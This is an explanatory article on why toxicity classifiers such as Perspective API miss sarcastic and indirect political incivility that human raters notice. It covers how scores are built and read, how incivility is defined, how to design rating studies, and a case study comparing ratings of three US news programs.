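# How toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API miss sarcastic and indirect incivility that human raters notice

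## What toxicity classifiers score and what political incivility means

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a reader is to find a text rude or disrespectful. Political scientists use these classifiers to measure incivility, roughly speech that breaks norms of respect in political discussion, in more speeches, broadcasts and posts than people could rate by hand. The classifiers often miss sarcasm. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared scores from the most widely used classifier, Perspective API, with human judgment. People rated an MSNBC passage mocking the president's idea of Fourth of July fireworks 7.63 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective API gave it 0.10 out of 1.

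Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free web service that scores text sent in by websites and researchers. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw wanted to stop abuse from driving people out of online conversations, and its definition of toxicity still reflects that aim.

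### From crowd labels to a score

Building a classifier starts with examples that people have labeled. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected such examples for *Ex Machina*, the published forerunner of Perspective, which aimed to count personal attacks among the 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They paid online crowd workers to say whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and collected at least ten answers for each of 115,737 comments. In a random sample, a majority of workers saw an attack in only 0.9% of comments, too few for a model to learn from, so the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. In that batch the share was 16.9%.

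Wulczyn and colleagues then trained a model that broke each comment into short strings of characters and learned which strings went with which labels. The workers often disagreed (their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity), so the researchers trained the model on the share of workers who saw an attack. If seven in ten did, the target was 0.7 instead of a simple "attack" label. Models trained this way predicted even the majority verdict better than models trained only on majority verdicts. The resulting score predicts the share of raters who would object to the comment, and by two standard measures it did so better than the pooled opinion of three crowd workers.

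Perspective was trained the same way, with more data. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They saw the comment without the conversation around it, so a worker who could not tell that a remark was ironic may well have rated it harmless. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists one public batch of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments rated by 5,000 workers. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training set had grown to 38 million records, most of them English, which Jigsaw drew from text that clients had sent to the service. Rieder and Skop describe the trained model as applying a statistical form of "if-then", in which certain words and combinations of words raise the score.

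The score is a number between 0 and 1, but many uses require a yes or no, so the user picks a threshold and counts every text above it as toxic. Thresholds vary a good deal. Coral, a commenting platform for news sites, set 0.8 as its default, while Hede and colleagues counted a speaker's turn as toxic from 0.5. The choice can change a finding. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) collected tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two toxic tweets at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7, and the dates on which the abuse seemed to arrive also changed.

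### What Perspective's score means

In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Jigsaw calls each quality that Perspective API scores an attribute, and toxicity is the main one. Five others are in full production. The table defines them, drawing on Rieder and Skop and on aiXamine's *Perspective API*, a documentation page for a test that uses the service.

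| Attribute | What a high score is supposed to indicate |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | A rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that may drive people away |
| Severe toxicity | Very toxic language; the score reacts much less to mild cases such as friendly swearing |
| Identity attack | Hostility toward someone because of their identity |
| Insult | An insulting, inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group |
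| Profanity | Swearing and other obscene language |
| Threat | An intention to hurt a person or group |

None of the six attributes covers mockery or condescension, although "insult" comes close. Jigsaw knew of this gap, and its research page lists a dataset it made with the University of Oxford, which contains 44,000 comments labeled for sarcasm, antagonism and condescension.

The crowd workers were told to look for a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, *or* one otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that either condition was enough under these instructions, whereas the public definition requires both. A researcher who quotes the public definition is therefore describing a narrower category than the one the model learned.

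A toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, not how severe the insult is. A mild swear word that everyone notices can therefore score higher than a cruel remark that half the readers miss. Vidgen and colleagues add that a doubled score doesn't mean that toxicity is twice as likely or twice as strong. Scores rank texts, but the differences between them have no fixed meaning.

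A Perspective score needs careful interpretation even when read as a probability. A passage of Perspective's documentation, quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot" with a score of 0.8 and explains that 8 people in 10 would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading. Jigsaw set the scale on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real parliament or news program. Suppose a score of 0.7 correctly gives the probability of toxicity in that collection, so that the odds are 7 to 3. In a corpus where one text in ten is toxic, and where toxic and harmless texts otherwise score as they did in the collection, the odds for the same score drop to 7 to 27, a probability of about 0.21. Where one text in a hundred is toxic, the probability is about 0.02.

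The tweets to British candidates gave a very similar answer. Vidgen and colleagues drew 1,000 of them, evenly spread over the range of scores, and had five trained annotators judge each one by Perspective's own definition. A score of about 0.7 matched a probability of about 0.2. That figure depends on who does the judging, since the most lenient annotator found 12 toxic tweets in the thousand and the strictest found 103. Nearly all the low-scoring tweets struck the annotators as harmless, which is a point in the classifier's favor: abuse that strangers send to politicians is mostly blunt, and in such a corpus misses may be uncommon. (A tiny rate of misses can still add up, because most tweets score low.)

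Perspective has two practical limits that matter particularly for political texts. It scores each text without considering the speaker, the target or the preceding remark. It also scores only the first 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite Talas and Hutchings and note that Jigsaw's documentation omits this limit. That is about 85 words of English, which covers most tweets but only a small part of a speech.

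### A moderator's tool in political research

Jigsaw built Perspective for people who run discussions and lists three uses: giving commenters feedback on what they write, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter what they see. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a standard information sheet for machine-learning models, includes an example sheet for Perspective that rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. Ranking legislators by average toxicity comes close to judging individuals.

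The two jobs require different things from a score. A moderator with ten thousand comments to review needs the worst ones ranked near the top. The moderator loses a few seconds on a harmless comment ranked too high, and readers may still report a nasty one ranked too low. The difference between 0.08 and 0.15 doesn't matter because moderators don't act on either score.

Political scientists mostly want an average score for a senator, a news program or a year of parliamentary debate. Nobody corrects the individual scores, and small differences at the bottom of the scale, where most political speech falls, directly affect the average. Random errors in the average shrink as the number of texts grows, but systematic errors, such as consistently missing sarcasm, do not. These errors distort comparisons when one speaker is more sarcastic than another. Hede and colleagues observed in 2021 that nobody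 had validated toxicity tools for this purpose in any domain, and that the evidence supporting their use in moderation covered only online comments.

Researchers used Perspective widely anyway. Hartmann and colleagues searched three scholarly databases and found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested the classifier, usually as a baseline for a new system. Another 61 used it to score the output of language models, and 29 used it to filter their training data. Fifty used it to measure something about society, such as political incivility on Twitter, and the remaining 18 were critiques. The count of 50 is probably too low, because the search relied heavily on a computational linguistics database and took only 14 records from Web of Science, which covers many political science journals. A later citation check also found a dozen papers that the search terms had missed.

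All of these researchers will lose access to Perspective when the service ends on December 31, 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no help with moving to another one. To keep some record of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive pairs scores with record numbers but leaves out the texts, which users must get from the original datasets.

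The archive can help someone check a past study only if the study's texts are among the 77 datasets, and even then the scores may differ from those the study used. Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without giving users a version number, so the date of a query is the best available clue to which model produced a score. Nobody will be able to score new speeches with Perspective after December.

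### Incivility, direct and indirect

Political scientists were studying incivility in Congress and on television before toxicity classifiers existed. Scholars disagree about which norm violations count as incivility, but most would include name-calling. A politician who calls an opponent an idiot on the floor of a legislature is both uncivil and toxic.

Much disrespect in politics is harder to notice. Sarcasm is saying something other than what one means, often the opposite, to mock or criticize. A member who greets a latecomer with "How good of the gentleman to find time for us" is using praise to rebuke him. Indirect incivility is a wider category that covers any disrespect the listener has to infer because the words contain no insult, slur or profanity. "Some of us read the bill before we voted on it" is indirect but not sarcastic, because the speaker means it literally and implies that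 others didn't read the bill. Some sarcasm isn't uncivil, such as teasing between colleagues or a sarcastic remark about the weather.

A low score for a sarcastic attack is partly a mistake by Jigsaw's own standard. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers disrespectful comments and makes no exception for politely worded disrespect. If most readers find a passage rude, it should score high.

The other half of the definition fits political speech less well. A television viewer has no discussion to leave and may tune in to hear the other party ridiculed. Even online, Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxic speech reliably drives people away. They cite an experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic posts from social media feeds and found that people then spent less time there. Hartmann and colleagues also criticize studies that set out to measure political incivility but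 report toxicity scores without mentioning the difference. How much the difference matters depends on the material, and in a corpus of shouted insults the two measures may give nearly the same results.

### Measuring agreement between scores and people

To test how well a classifier can stand in for human raters, researchers have people rate a set of texts and compare their ratings with the classifier's scores. A miss is a text that the raters judge uncivil but the classifier scores as harmless. A false alarm is a text that the raters judge civil but the classifier scores as toxic. This section uses invented numbers to explain the usual measures.

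Two politicians have each given 50 short speeches. Human raters find ten uncivil speeches from each. Politician A insults opponents outright, and politician B prefers sarcasm. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 produces these results:

| | Speeches | Uncivil to raters | Flagged by classifier | Correctly flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 50 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
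| Politician B | 50 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

Recall is the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags, here 8 of 20, or 0.40. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are uncivil, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. Improving one can worsen the other. Flagging every text, for example, gives perfect recall but poor precision. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines the two. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.64 ÷ 1.20, or about 0.53. It is closer to the lower of the two figures, so good precision can't fully make up for poor recall.

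The overall figures hide the most serious problem, which is that recall is 0.70 for politician A and 0.10 for politician B. Raters judged 20% of each politician's speeches uncivil, but a researcher who relied on the classifier would report 16% for A and 4% for B. This fourfold difference comes entirely from uneven error, meaning error whose rate differs between the things being compared.

Correlation doesn't require a threshold. It measures how closely scores rise and fall with human ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose people rated five of the speeches 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 for incivility on a ten-point scale, and the classifier scored them 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.10. The last speech was sarcastic, and the classifier missed it. The correlation is 0.51, but it would have been 0.97 if the sarcastic speech had scored 0.90. A moderate correlation can therefore come from a classifier that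 is roughly right about every text or from one that is right about most texts but misses one kind. Distinguishing the two requires reading the texts.

Adjusting a classifier's threshold can make its total count accurate while many individual comments remain misclassified. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 for their Wikipedia classifier because it made misses and false alarms equally common, with precision and recall both at 0.63. In 100,000 random comments, of which about 900 are attacks, such a classifier finds some 567 attacks, misses 333 and wrongly flags another 333 comments. It flags about 900 comments in all, which matches the number of attacks, even though it misses more than a third of them. The researchers also checked that the estimates held within groups, for instance for each year and for registered and anonymous authors. Estimates for the two politicians would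 fail that check. A lower threshold might raise their combined total to 20, but largely by flagging more of A's speeches, unless B's sarcasm scored just below the old threshold.

Developers also often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On English text from Perspective's own traffic, Lees and colleagues report an AUC of 0.974 for the version of the service then in use. However, that model was trained on crowd labels of the same kind as those in the test, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that such agreement is better evidence that a model follows a labeling scheme than that the scheme captures toxicity. Lees and colleagues also tested their new models on covert toxicity, which includes veiled slights such as microaggressions. The best of them reached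 0.607 after extra training for that task.

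## Deciding whether sarcasm counts and collecting human ratings

A low score for a sarcastic speech is a miss only if the researcher set out to measure something that includes sarcasm. Scholars define incivility in several ways. If a member greets a latecomer with "How good of the gentleman to find time for us," the remark is plainly uncivil by some definitions and harmless by others.

### Which definitions cover sarcasm

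Mutz and Reeves (2005), in *The New Videomalaise*, treated incivility as a breach of the manners people expect face to face. They hired actors to play two congressional candidates on a talk show and filmed each debate twice with the same arguments. In the uncivil version, the candidates added asides such as "You're really missing the point here Neil", raised their voices and rolled their eyes. Viewers then rated the candidates from 0 to 8 on scales between opposites, including polite and rude, friendly and hostile, cooperative and quarrelsome, and calm and agitated.

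This approach includes sarcasm whenever it sounds rude or hostile, since viewers judge the impression a speaker makes. But the score still depends on the choice of scales. A deadpan remark might get 7 for rudeness and 1 for agitation, so averaging the scales will make calm sarcasm seem milder than shouting. Hede and colleagues used four scales of this kind for their news passages.

In their 2014 study of comments on a newspaper's website, Coe, Kenski and Rains defined incivility as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward a discussion, its participants or its topics. They looked for name-calling, vulgarity, accusations of lying, disparaging remarks and put-downs of how someone speaks. The greeting to the latecomer fits their definition but mostly falls outside this list, because it contains no name or vulgar word, and only a coder who interpreted the term broadly would call it disparaging.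 Researchers who train coders to look for these features largely exclude sarcasm, perhaps without meaning to.

In *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues openly make a similar choice. They scored about 6.5 million Facebook comments with Perspective and defined incivility by disrespectful tone and word choice, such as insults, profanity and racist terms. They warn that their findings may not apply to intolerance expressed without such words. Their definition also includes personal attacks, which can be sarcastic, but missing sarcasm is a smaller problem for a study like this than for one about contempt in general.

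Stryker and colleagues describe incivility as disrespectful behavior that tends to shut down a political discussion. Penzel, Lotan and colleagues (2023) adopted that definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Political Incivility on Social Media*, when they had crowd workers label 13,124 political tweets. The definition resembles Jigsaw's concern with people leaving a conversation. Sarcasm is hard to classify under it because raters have to guess whether a remark will silence someone or prompt a joke in reply.

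Rossini separates incivility, a matter of tone, from intolerance, which denies people or groups equal standing or rights. Penzel and colleagues used a similar distinction, letting workers label a tweet as impolite, intolerant, both or neither. In one of their examples of intolerance, the writer asks, without insults or profanity, why only black people can have organizations restricted to their own race without being called racist. Sarcasm can be merely rude, as when someone mocks an opponent's speaking style, or intolerant, as when someone congratulates naturalized citizens on "already" having opinions about the country, which questions their right to take part. A researcher interested only in intolerance can ignore most sarcasm but would still need to catch remarks like the one about naturalized citizens.

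### Arguments for and against counting sarcasm

Satire lets people without power criticize those who have it, and a sarcastic sentence can carry an argument. "The minister has met his target of setting no targets" gives voters information about the minister's record. Counting such lines as incivility might make an opposition look ruder than a government because the opposition's job is to criticize. *Incivility Does Not Exist*, by Vargiu, Nai and Garzia, cites scholars who argue that political elites use demands for civility to stigmatize minority views.

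The case for counting sarcasm is that listeners hear contempt for the target in praise that nobody could take literally, and the lack of a rude word may not soften it much. Mockery is also common. Sobieraj and Berry, whose work Vargiu and colleagues cite, studied ten weeks of political blogs, talk radio and cable news and found mockery among the most frequent forms of incivility. A measure that left it out would make politicians who mock their opponents look more civil than those who insult them.

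These positions are partly compatible, because satire can be both justified and uncivil. A researcher can count sarcasm that belittles a person or group, leave out sarcasm about a policy or event, and avoid presenting the total as a measure of wrongdoing. The two kinds of sarcasm are sometimes hard to distinguish, as with the minister's targets, so it helps to label sarcasm separately and publish the results with and without it.

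### Incivility as a perception

Vargiu and colleagues go further and conclude that incivility exists only as a perception. They define it as a breach of politeness norms that people consider inappropriate, and those norms vary with the person and the occasion. Their experiment, published in the April 2026 issue of the *Journal of Politics*, tested what changes people's perception of incivility.

In February 2024 the researchers showed 1,884 Americans pairs of invented congressional candidates. Participants read four posts from each candidate, the last of which attacked the opposing side. The researchers used three insults they had written, such as "Idiots, the lot of them! #Morons", and three sarcastic attacks, such as "Great times ahead with those superior thinkers". They also randomly varied other features, including the candidate's gender, party and self-description, the issue, whether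 the opponents had attacked first and whether the campaign had been civil so far. These features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Participants rated every attack from 0 to 100 for how impolite, unacceptable, abnormal and wrong it was, and the researchers combined these answers into one incivility rating.

Vargiu and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance. They mainly predicted that people would find an attack less uncivil where they expected attacks, for instance from an aggressive candidate or in a nasty campaign. None of the predictions held. Gender, political experience, retaliation and the issue made no measurable difference. The other two results were the opposite of what they predicted. Participants rated attacks 4.24 points more uncivil when the candidate claimed to value strength over kindness, and 3.56 points more uncivil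 when the campaign was already hostile. They suspect that the mentions of strength and insults made participants more alert.

Party loyalty also mattered, although the researchers had registered no prediction about it. Participants rated attacks by their own party's candidates 2.68 points less uncivil than attacks by candidates of unknown party, and attacks by the other party's candidates 3.93 points more uncivil. Some groups also saw less incivility overall, including people with authoritarian or populist attitudes and people who scored high on narcissism. These three patterns held for ridicule alone, but they are correlations, so the personality traits may not be the cause.

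The title *Incivility Does Not Exist* overstates these results. The largest effect is about 4 points on a 100-point scale, whereas the ratings had a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 23. The circumstances the researchers varied therefore shifted people's judgments slightly but didn't make them arbitrary. Since every message was an attack, the experiment can't show whether people would ever mistake an attack for a courteous remark.

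The results weaken the case for treating human ratings as a gold standard, a true value that a classifier ought to reproduce. Ratings are closer to survey results, because they record how particular people judged particular texts under specific conditions. A classifier still fails when it misses incivility that most listeners notice, but the choice of raters can also create apparent misses.

Suppose that 80% of a study's raters are Democrats and 20% are Republicans, and that raters in both parties score an attack 3.93 points higher when the speaker is from the other party and 2.68 points lower when the speaker is from their own, compared with the same attack from someone of unknown party. The average rating of a Republican's attack then rises by 0.8 × 3.93 − 0.2 × 2.68, or about 2.6 points. The average for a Democrat's attack changes by 0.2 × 3.93 − 0.8 × 2.68, or about −1.4 points, so identical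 remarks end up about 4 points apart. If the researcher counts every rating above 50 as uncivil, some remarks will count as uncivil only when a Republican makes them. A classifier that scores only the words would then seem to miss more incivility from Republicans than from Democrats. With equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters, the gap disappears.

### What context changes

In most toxicity datasets, people rated each comment without seeing its context, as Perspective's raters did. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) tested how context affects ratings, using 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Some crowd workers saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image of the post it answered. Both groups said whether the material was toxic and whether it was sarcastic.

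For 500 of the comments, the researchers also grouped workers by self-reported political leaning, and three workers from each group rated each version. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of comments, counting a comment as toxic or sarcastic if most of the relevant raters thought it was. Each cell gives the number from raters who saw the comment alone, then the number from raters who saw it in context.

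| Raters | Comments rated | Toxic | Sarcastic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1,500 | 422 → 467 | 161 → 250 | 55 → 104 |
| Left-leaning | 500 | 137 → 174 | 116 → 155 | 47 → 63 |
| Centrist | 500 | 117 → 155 | 78 → 88 | 29 → 42 |
| Right-leaning | 500 | 51 → 24 | 73 → 110 | 23 → 11 |

When raters saw comments in context, the number they found sarcastic rose by more than half. Sarcastic comments were somewhat more likely than others to count as toxic (42% against 29% in context), but most didn't. This is evidence against counting all sarcasm as uncivil, and equally against counting none of it.

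Showing raters the context increased the number of comments judged toxic, and the whole net increase was among comments also judged sarcastic. Comments judged both toxic and sarcastic rose from 55 to 104, while toxic comments without sarcasm went from 367 to 363. This suggests that raters who see a remark alone miss sarcastic attacks, but the evidence is limited because workers who saw the context judged the comment and the post together, so a nasty image could make the whole item toxic. When asked which part was toxic, they pointed to the comment in 81.2% of cases. Toxic verdicts made up 37.9% of all individual judgments in context, so workers found the comment itself toxic in perhaps 31% of judgments (0.812 × 37.9%), compared with 33.5% without context. Context may therefore have revealed more sarcasm without making the comments themselves look more toxic overall. A sarcastic image could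 also have inflated the sarcasm count.

Madhyastha and colleagues call the overall effect of context on toxicity significant, but they report a p-value above 0.05, which is not significant by the usual standard. A new study could avoid some of this uncertainty by showing raters the context and asking them to rate only the remark.

The political differences are larger. Right-leaning raters also found more sarcasm in context, but they judged only 11 of the 110 sarcastic comments toxic, while left-leaning raters judged 63 of 155 toxic. Both groups noticed the sarcasm but disagreed about whether it did any harm. The size of the gap is uncertain because each worker could rate at most 50 comments, so the 1,500 judgments behind each group's figures could have come from as few as 30 people. The workers also lived in different countries, where left and right mean different things. Without knowing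 whom each comment mocked, we can't tell whether right-leaning raters were defending their own side or were more tolerant of rude comments.

### Designing the rating task

Raters and the classifier should get the same words. Perspective has a 501-character limit, so raters who read a 300-word speech with the jibe at the end are judging words the classifier never processed. Dividing speeches into passages of about 80 words solves that problem but can separate a sarcastic line from the remark that prompted it. One remedy is to print the preceding passage in gray and tell raters to judge only the text in black.

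Recordings raise a similar problem. Voices and faces conveyed much of the incivility in Mutz and Reeves's debates, and a transcript would keep only the asides. They note that Funk's earlier study, which presented incivility in Congress in print, found effects in the expected direction that were too weak to be statistically significant. For a fair test of a text classifier, raters should read transcripts. A second group can watch recordings of some of the same passages. The difference between the two groups' ratings then shows how much incivility the transcripts left out, which no text classifier could detect.

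Researchers need degrees of incivility to calculate a correlation, and they can record these on a scale from 0 to 100 or between pairs of opposites. They need yes-or-no labels to calculate recall and precision, but they can convert scale ratings into labels afterward and can't do the reverse. To check Perspective on their Facebook comments, Kim and colleagues instead had crowd workers compare pairs of comments, then estimated each comment's toxicity from the results. The estimates corresponded strongly with Perspective's scores. Comparisons spare raters from deciding what a 60 means, but they only rank texts and can't show how many are uncivil.

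Majority votes are risky for sarcasm because part of the audience often misses it. Suppose that 40% of people find a passage uncivil. Three randomly chosen raters will produce an "uncivil" majority about 35% of the time, and nine raters only about 27% of the time. Adding raters therefore makes a "civil" label more likely, and that label leaves no record of the 40% who disagree. Recording the share of raters who object keeps their view in the data. Counting a passage as uncivil if any rater objects can flag almost everything. In the Reddit study, 94% of comments had at least one rater who called them toxic, but only about 30% were toxic by majority vote.

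The partisan effects are a reason to hide speakers' names and parties, and the classifier's scores, from raters. Hiding names won't be enough, because a speech praising one party's tax plan reveals the speaker's side. The panel should therefore have equal numbers of raters from each party, and the researcher should report the average ratings from each party's raters separately before combining them.

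The question about sarcasm should come after the one about incivility. In pilot tests, Madhyastha and colleagues found that workers who saw all the questions in advance, including requests to mark the toxic parts, tended to exaggerate toxicity. They therefore hid those requests until a worker had called an item toxic. A researcher studying sarcasm could likewise wait until a rater has called a remark uncivil before asking whether the speaker meant the words literally and whom the remark targeted. The researcher can then use the answers to calculate recall separately for sarcastic attacks, indirect attacks meant literally, and open insults.

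Raters also need some training, at least to exclude careless ones. Penzel and colleagues gave candidates six practice tweets, explained their mistakes and accepted those who got at least four right. Each batch of 15 tweets then included two with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who failed those checks.

The usual measure of consistency among raters is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the part of the Reddit study that grouped raters by politics, raters agreed 57% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 53%, so kappa was only 0.09. In the part that compared men and women, kappa was 0.36 without context and 0.20 with it. Penzel and colleagues' trained American workers reached 0.57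 on whether a tweet was uncivil.

Training may account for part of that difference, though the texts also differed. Trained raters learn to apply the researcher's definition, which is useful if the definition is a list of features but makes them unsuitable for a study of how ordinary listeners react.

High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that they have understood indirect remarks either. When Penzel and colleagues compared their workers' labels with an expert's on 300 tweets, the workers' F1 was 0.74 for impoliteness and 0.75 for intolerance. On tweets where the workers strongly agreed, F1 rose to 0.85 for impoliteness but barely changed, at 0.74, for intolerance, which people more often imply than state.

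### Why the sample needs low-scoring texts

Uncivil texts are rare in most collections, so researchers may use a classifier to pick the texts for people to rate. Penzel and colleagues did this for part of their sample, choosing tweets with high scores on several of Perspective's attributes. Workers judged 53.2% of them uncivil, and 81% of the uncivil ones were impolite. The researchers chose other tweets by the author's behavior, favoring new accounts and those that posted at least daily. Only 25.9% of these were uncivil, but intolerance made up a larger share of the incivility. Combining methods suited their aim of training a new classifier on varied examples. However, the tweets that Perspective picked can't be used to measure what it misses, because they were all chosen for their high scores.

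In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 200 of 10,000 speeches. A researcher randomly selects 100 of the flagged speeches and 400 of the unflagged ones for people to rate.

| | Speeches in collection | Speeches rated | Uncivil among those rated | Estimated uncivil in collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 400 | 16 | 392 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 96 | 552 |

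If the researcher had rated only flagged speeches, precision would have been 0.80, but the ratings would not have revealed any misses. The 400 low-scoring speeches contain 16 uncivil ones that the classifier missed. It flagged 80 of the 96 uncivil speeches in the sample, but this recall of 0.83 is too high because low-scoring speeches are underrepresented. Each rated speech from the flagged group represents 2 in the collection, while each low-scoring one represents 24.5. After weighting, the classifier found 160 of an estimated 552 uncivil speeches, a recall of 0.29.

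That estimate is rough because finding 16 uncivil speeches among 400 is compatible with a true rate between about 2.5% and 6.4%, which puts recall between roughly 0.20 and 0.40. Rating more low-scoring speeches would narrow the range, but rating more flagged ones would hardly help. The researcher should record how likely each speech was to enter the sample, because the same weights are needed later to correct estimates for the whole collection.

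A simple random sample of 500 would need no weights, but it would contain only about ten flagged speeches, too few to measure precision well. Spreading the sample evenly over the range of scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did, also ensures that low-scoring texts get read. Choosing speeches because they look sarcastic will turn up vivid examples, but the researcher can't use them to estimate how common misses are without knowing what share of all sarcastic speeches the search could find.

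Comparing politicians requires rating low-scoring speeches from each, since one may be far more sarcastic than another. At a miss rate of 4%, 100 low-scoring speeches by one politician would contain about four misses, too few to distinguish that politician from a colleague with two or seven. A study of a hundred legislators could easily need tens of thousands of ratings. Researchers with a smaller budget would do better to compare two parties or two periods, drawing several hundred low-scoring speeches from each.

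## Comparing scores with ratings: three American news programs

To test Perspective on political speech, Hede and colleagues had people rate the same news broadcasts that the classifier scored. They compared the results for passages of about a minute and for whole programs. Perspective ranked the programs differently than the human raters did. The researchers attributed part of this difference to sarcasm, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that the rankings differed.

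### How people rated the broadcasts

The researchers chose *PBS NewsHour*, a nightly newscast on public television; *The Rachel Maddow Show*, a liberal opinion program on MSNBC; and *Hannity*, a conservative opinion program on Fox News. They used 51 transcripts from 17 days in February 2019 when all three programs aired. The raters were University of Pennsylvania undergraduates paid $15 an hour.

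One student read each transcript and marked the speaker turns that seemed particularly uncivil or notably civil. (A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks.) Most of the marked turns were 40 to 50 words long. A research assistant extracted a passage of about 200 words around each one to give later raters context. The researchers also added passages picked at random. The table shows how the 219 passages were chosen.

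| Program | Around an uncivil turn | Around a civil turn | Random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* (Fox) | 81 | 12 | 23 | 116 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC) | 13 | 23 | 8 | 44 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 11 | 31 | 17 | 59 |
| All | 105 | 66 | 48 | 219 |

Two other students, who didn't know why each passage was in the set, rated it on ten-point scales for the four pairs of opposites from Mutz and Reeves. Every batch of 15 passages mixed the three programs in random order. The civil end of the scale was sometimes on the left, sometimes on the right, which made it hard to click down one column without reading. The researchers averaged the four scales and the two raters to get one rating per passage, from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil).

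The raters agreed well. They worked in six pairs, and the correlation within each pair ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, with only one pair below 0.75. On average, their ratings of a passage differed by about one point. They also confirmed the first reader's choices without knowing them. Of the 105 passages built around an uncivil turn, only three received a rating below 5, and all three were just under it.

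Perspective scored each of the 219 passages as a single text. The researchers also ran every speaker turn in the 51 transcripts through Perspective and counted those that scored 0.5 or higher.

### Two different rankings

The first table gives the results for passages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals show roughly how far each average could be off by chance.

| Program | Passages | Average human rating (1 to 10) | Average toxicity score (0 to 1) |
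|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* | 116 | 7.09 [6.85, 7.33] | 0.33 [0.30, 0.37] |
| *Maddow* | 44 | 4.97 [4.43, 6.00] | 0.15 [0.12, 0.17] |
| *NewsHour* | 59 | 3.87 [3.56, 4.18] | 0.17 [0.14, 0.19] |

The second gives the number of uncivil turns per broadcast, first as the student reader marked them and then as Perspective flagged them.

| Program | Transcripts | Turns marked by a reader | Turns flagged by Perspective |
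|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* | 17 | 4.53 [2.62, 6.44] | 6.18 [3.86, 8.49] |
| *Maddow* | 17 | 1.24 [0.40, 2.08] | 0.29 [−0.01, 0.60] |
| *NewsHour* | 17 | 0.29 [−0.06, 0.65] | 1.41 [0.60, 2.23] |

(The upper limit of 6.00 for *Maddow*'s human rating looks like a misprint. The other intervals for human ratings are symmetrical around the average, and a symmetrical one here would end at about 5.51.)

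In both tables people put *Hannity* first, *Maddow* second and the *NewsHour* last. Perspective also put *Hannity* first, but it reversed the other two.

For passages, the reversal is tiny. The two average scores differ by 0.02, and their intervals overlap. Hede and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the intervals imply a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors, and significance usually requires about 2. Both can be right, because a test that compares ranks, like the one they used for the human ratings, can detect a shift that doesn't show in the averages. It is safer to conclude that Perspective scored the two programs about the same, although people rated them more than a point apart.

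The reversal for single turns is much larger. Multiplying the per-broadcast figures by 17, the number of broadcasts, shows that the reader marked 21 turns on *Maddow* and 5 on the *NewsHour*, while Perspective flagged 5 on *Maddow* and 24 on the *NewsHour*. These counts cover every turn of every broadcast, so they can't result from deliberately choosing uncivil passages.

However, counts of flagged segments depend partly on a program's format, since a program with many short turns has more chances to cross the threshold than one with long monologues. A word count elsewhere in the study suggests that this matters, as common words from one long list appeared in 723 segments of *Maddow* and 1,708 of the *NewsHour*. Perspective flagged nearly five times as many segments of the *NewsHour* as of *Maddow*, but only about twice as many relative to those numbers (1.4% against 0.7%).

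The reader's totals also don't match the passage set, which contains 11 *NewsHour* passages built around uncivil turns, although the reader supposedly marked only 5. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Going by the passages, the two programs would be nearly level at 13 and 11, so the gap in uncivil turns marked by the reader is less certain than it appears in the table. Perspective's ratio of 5 to 24 would be wrong by either count.

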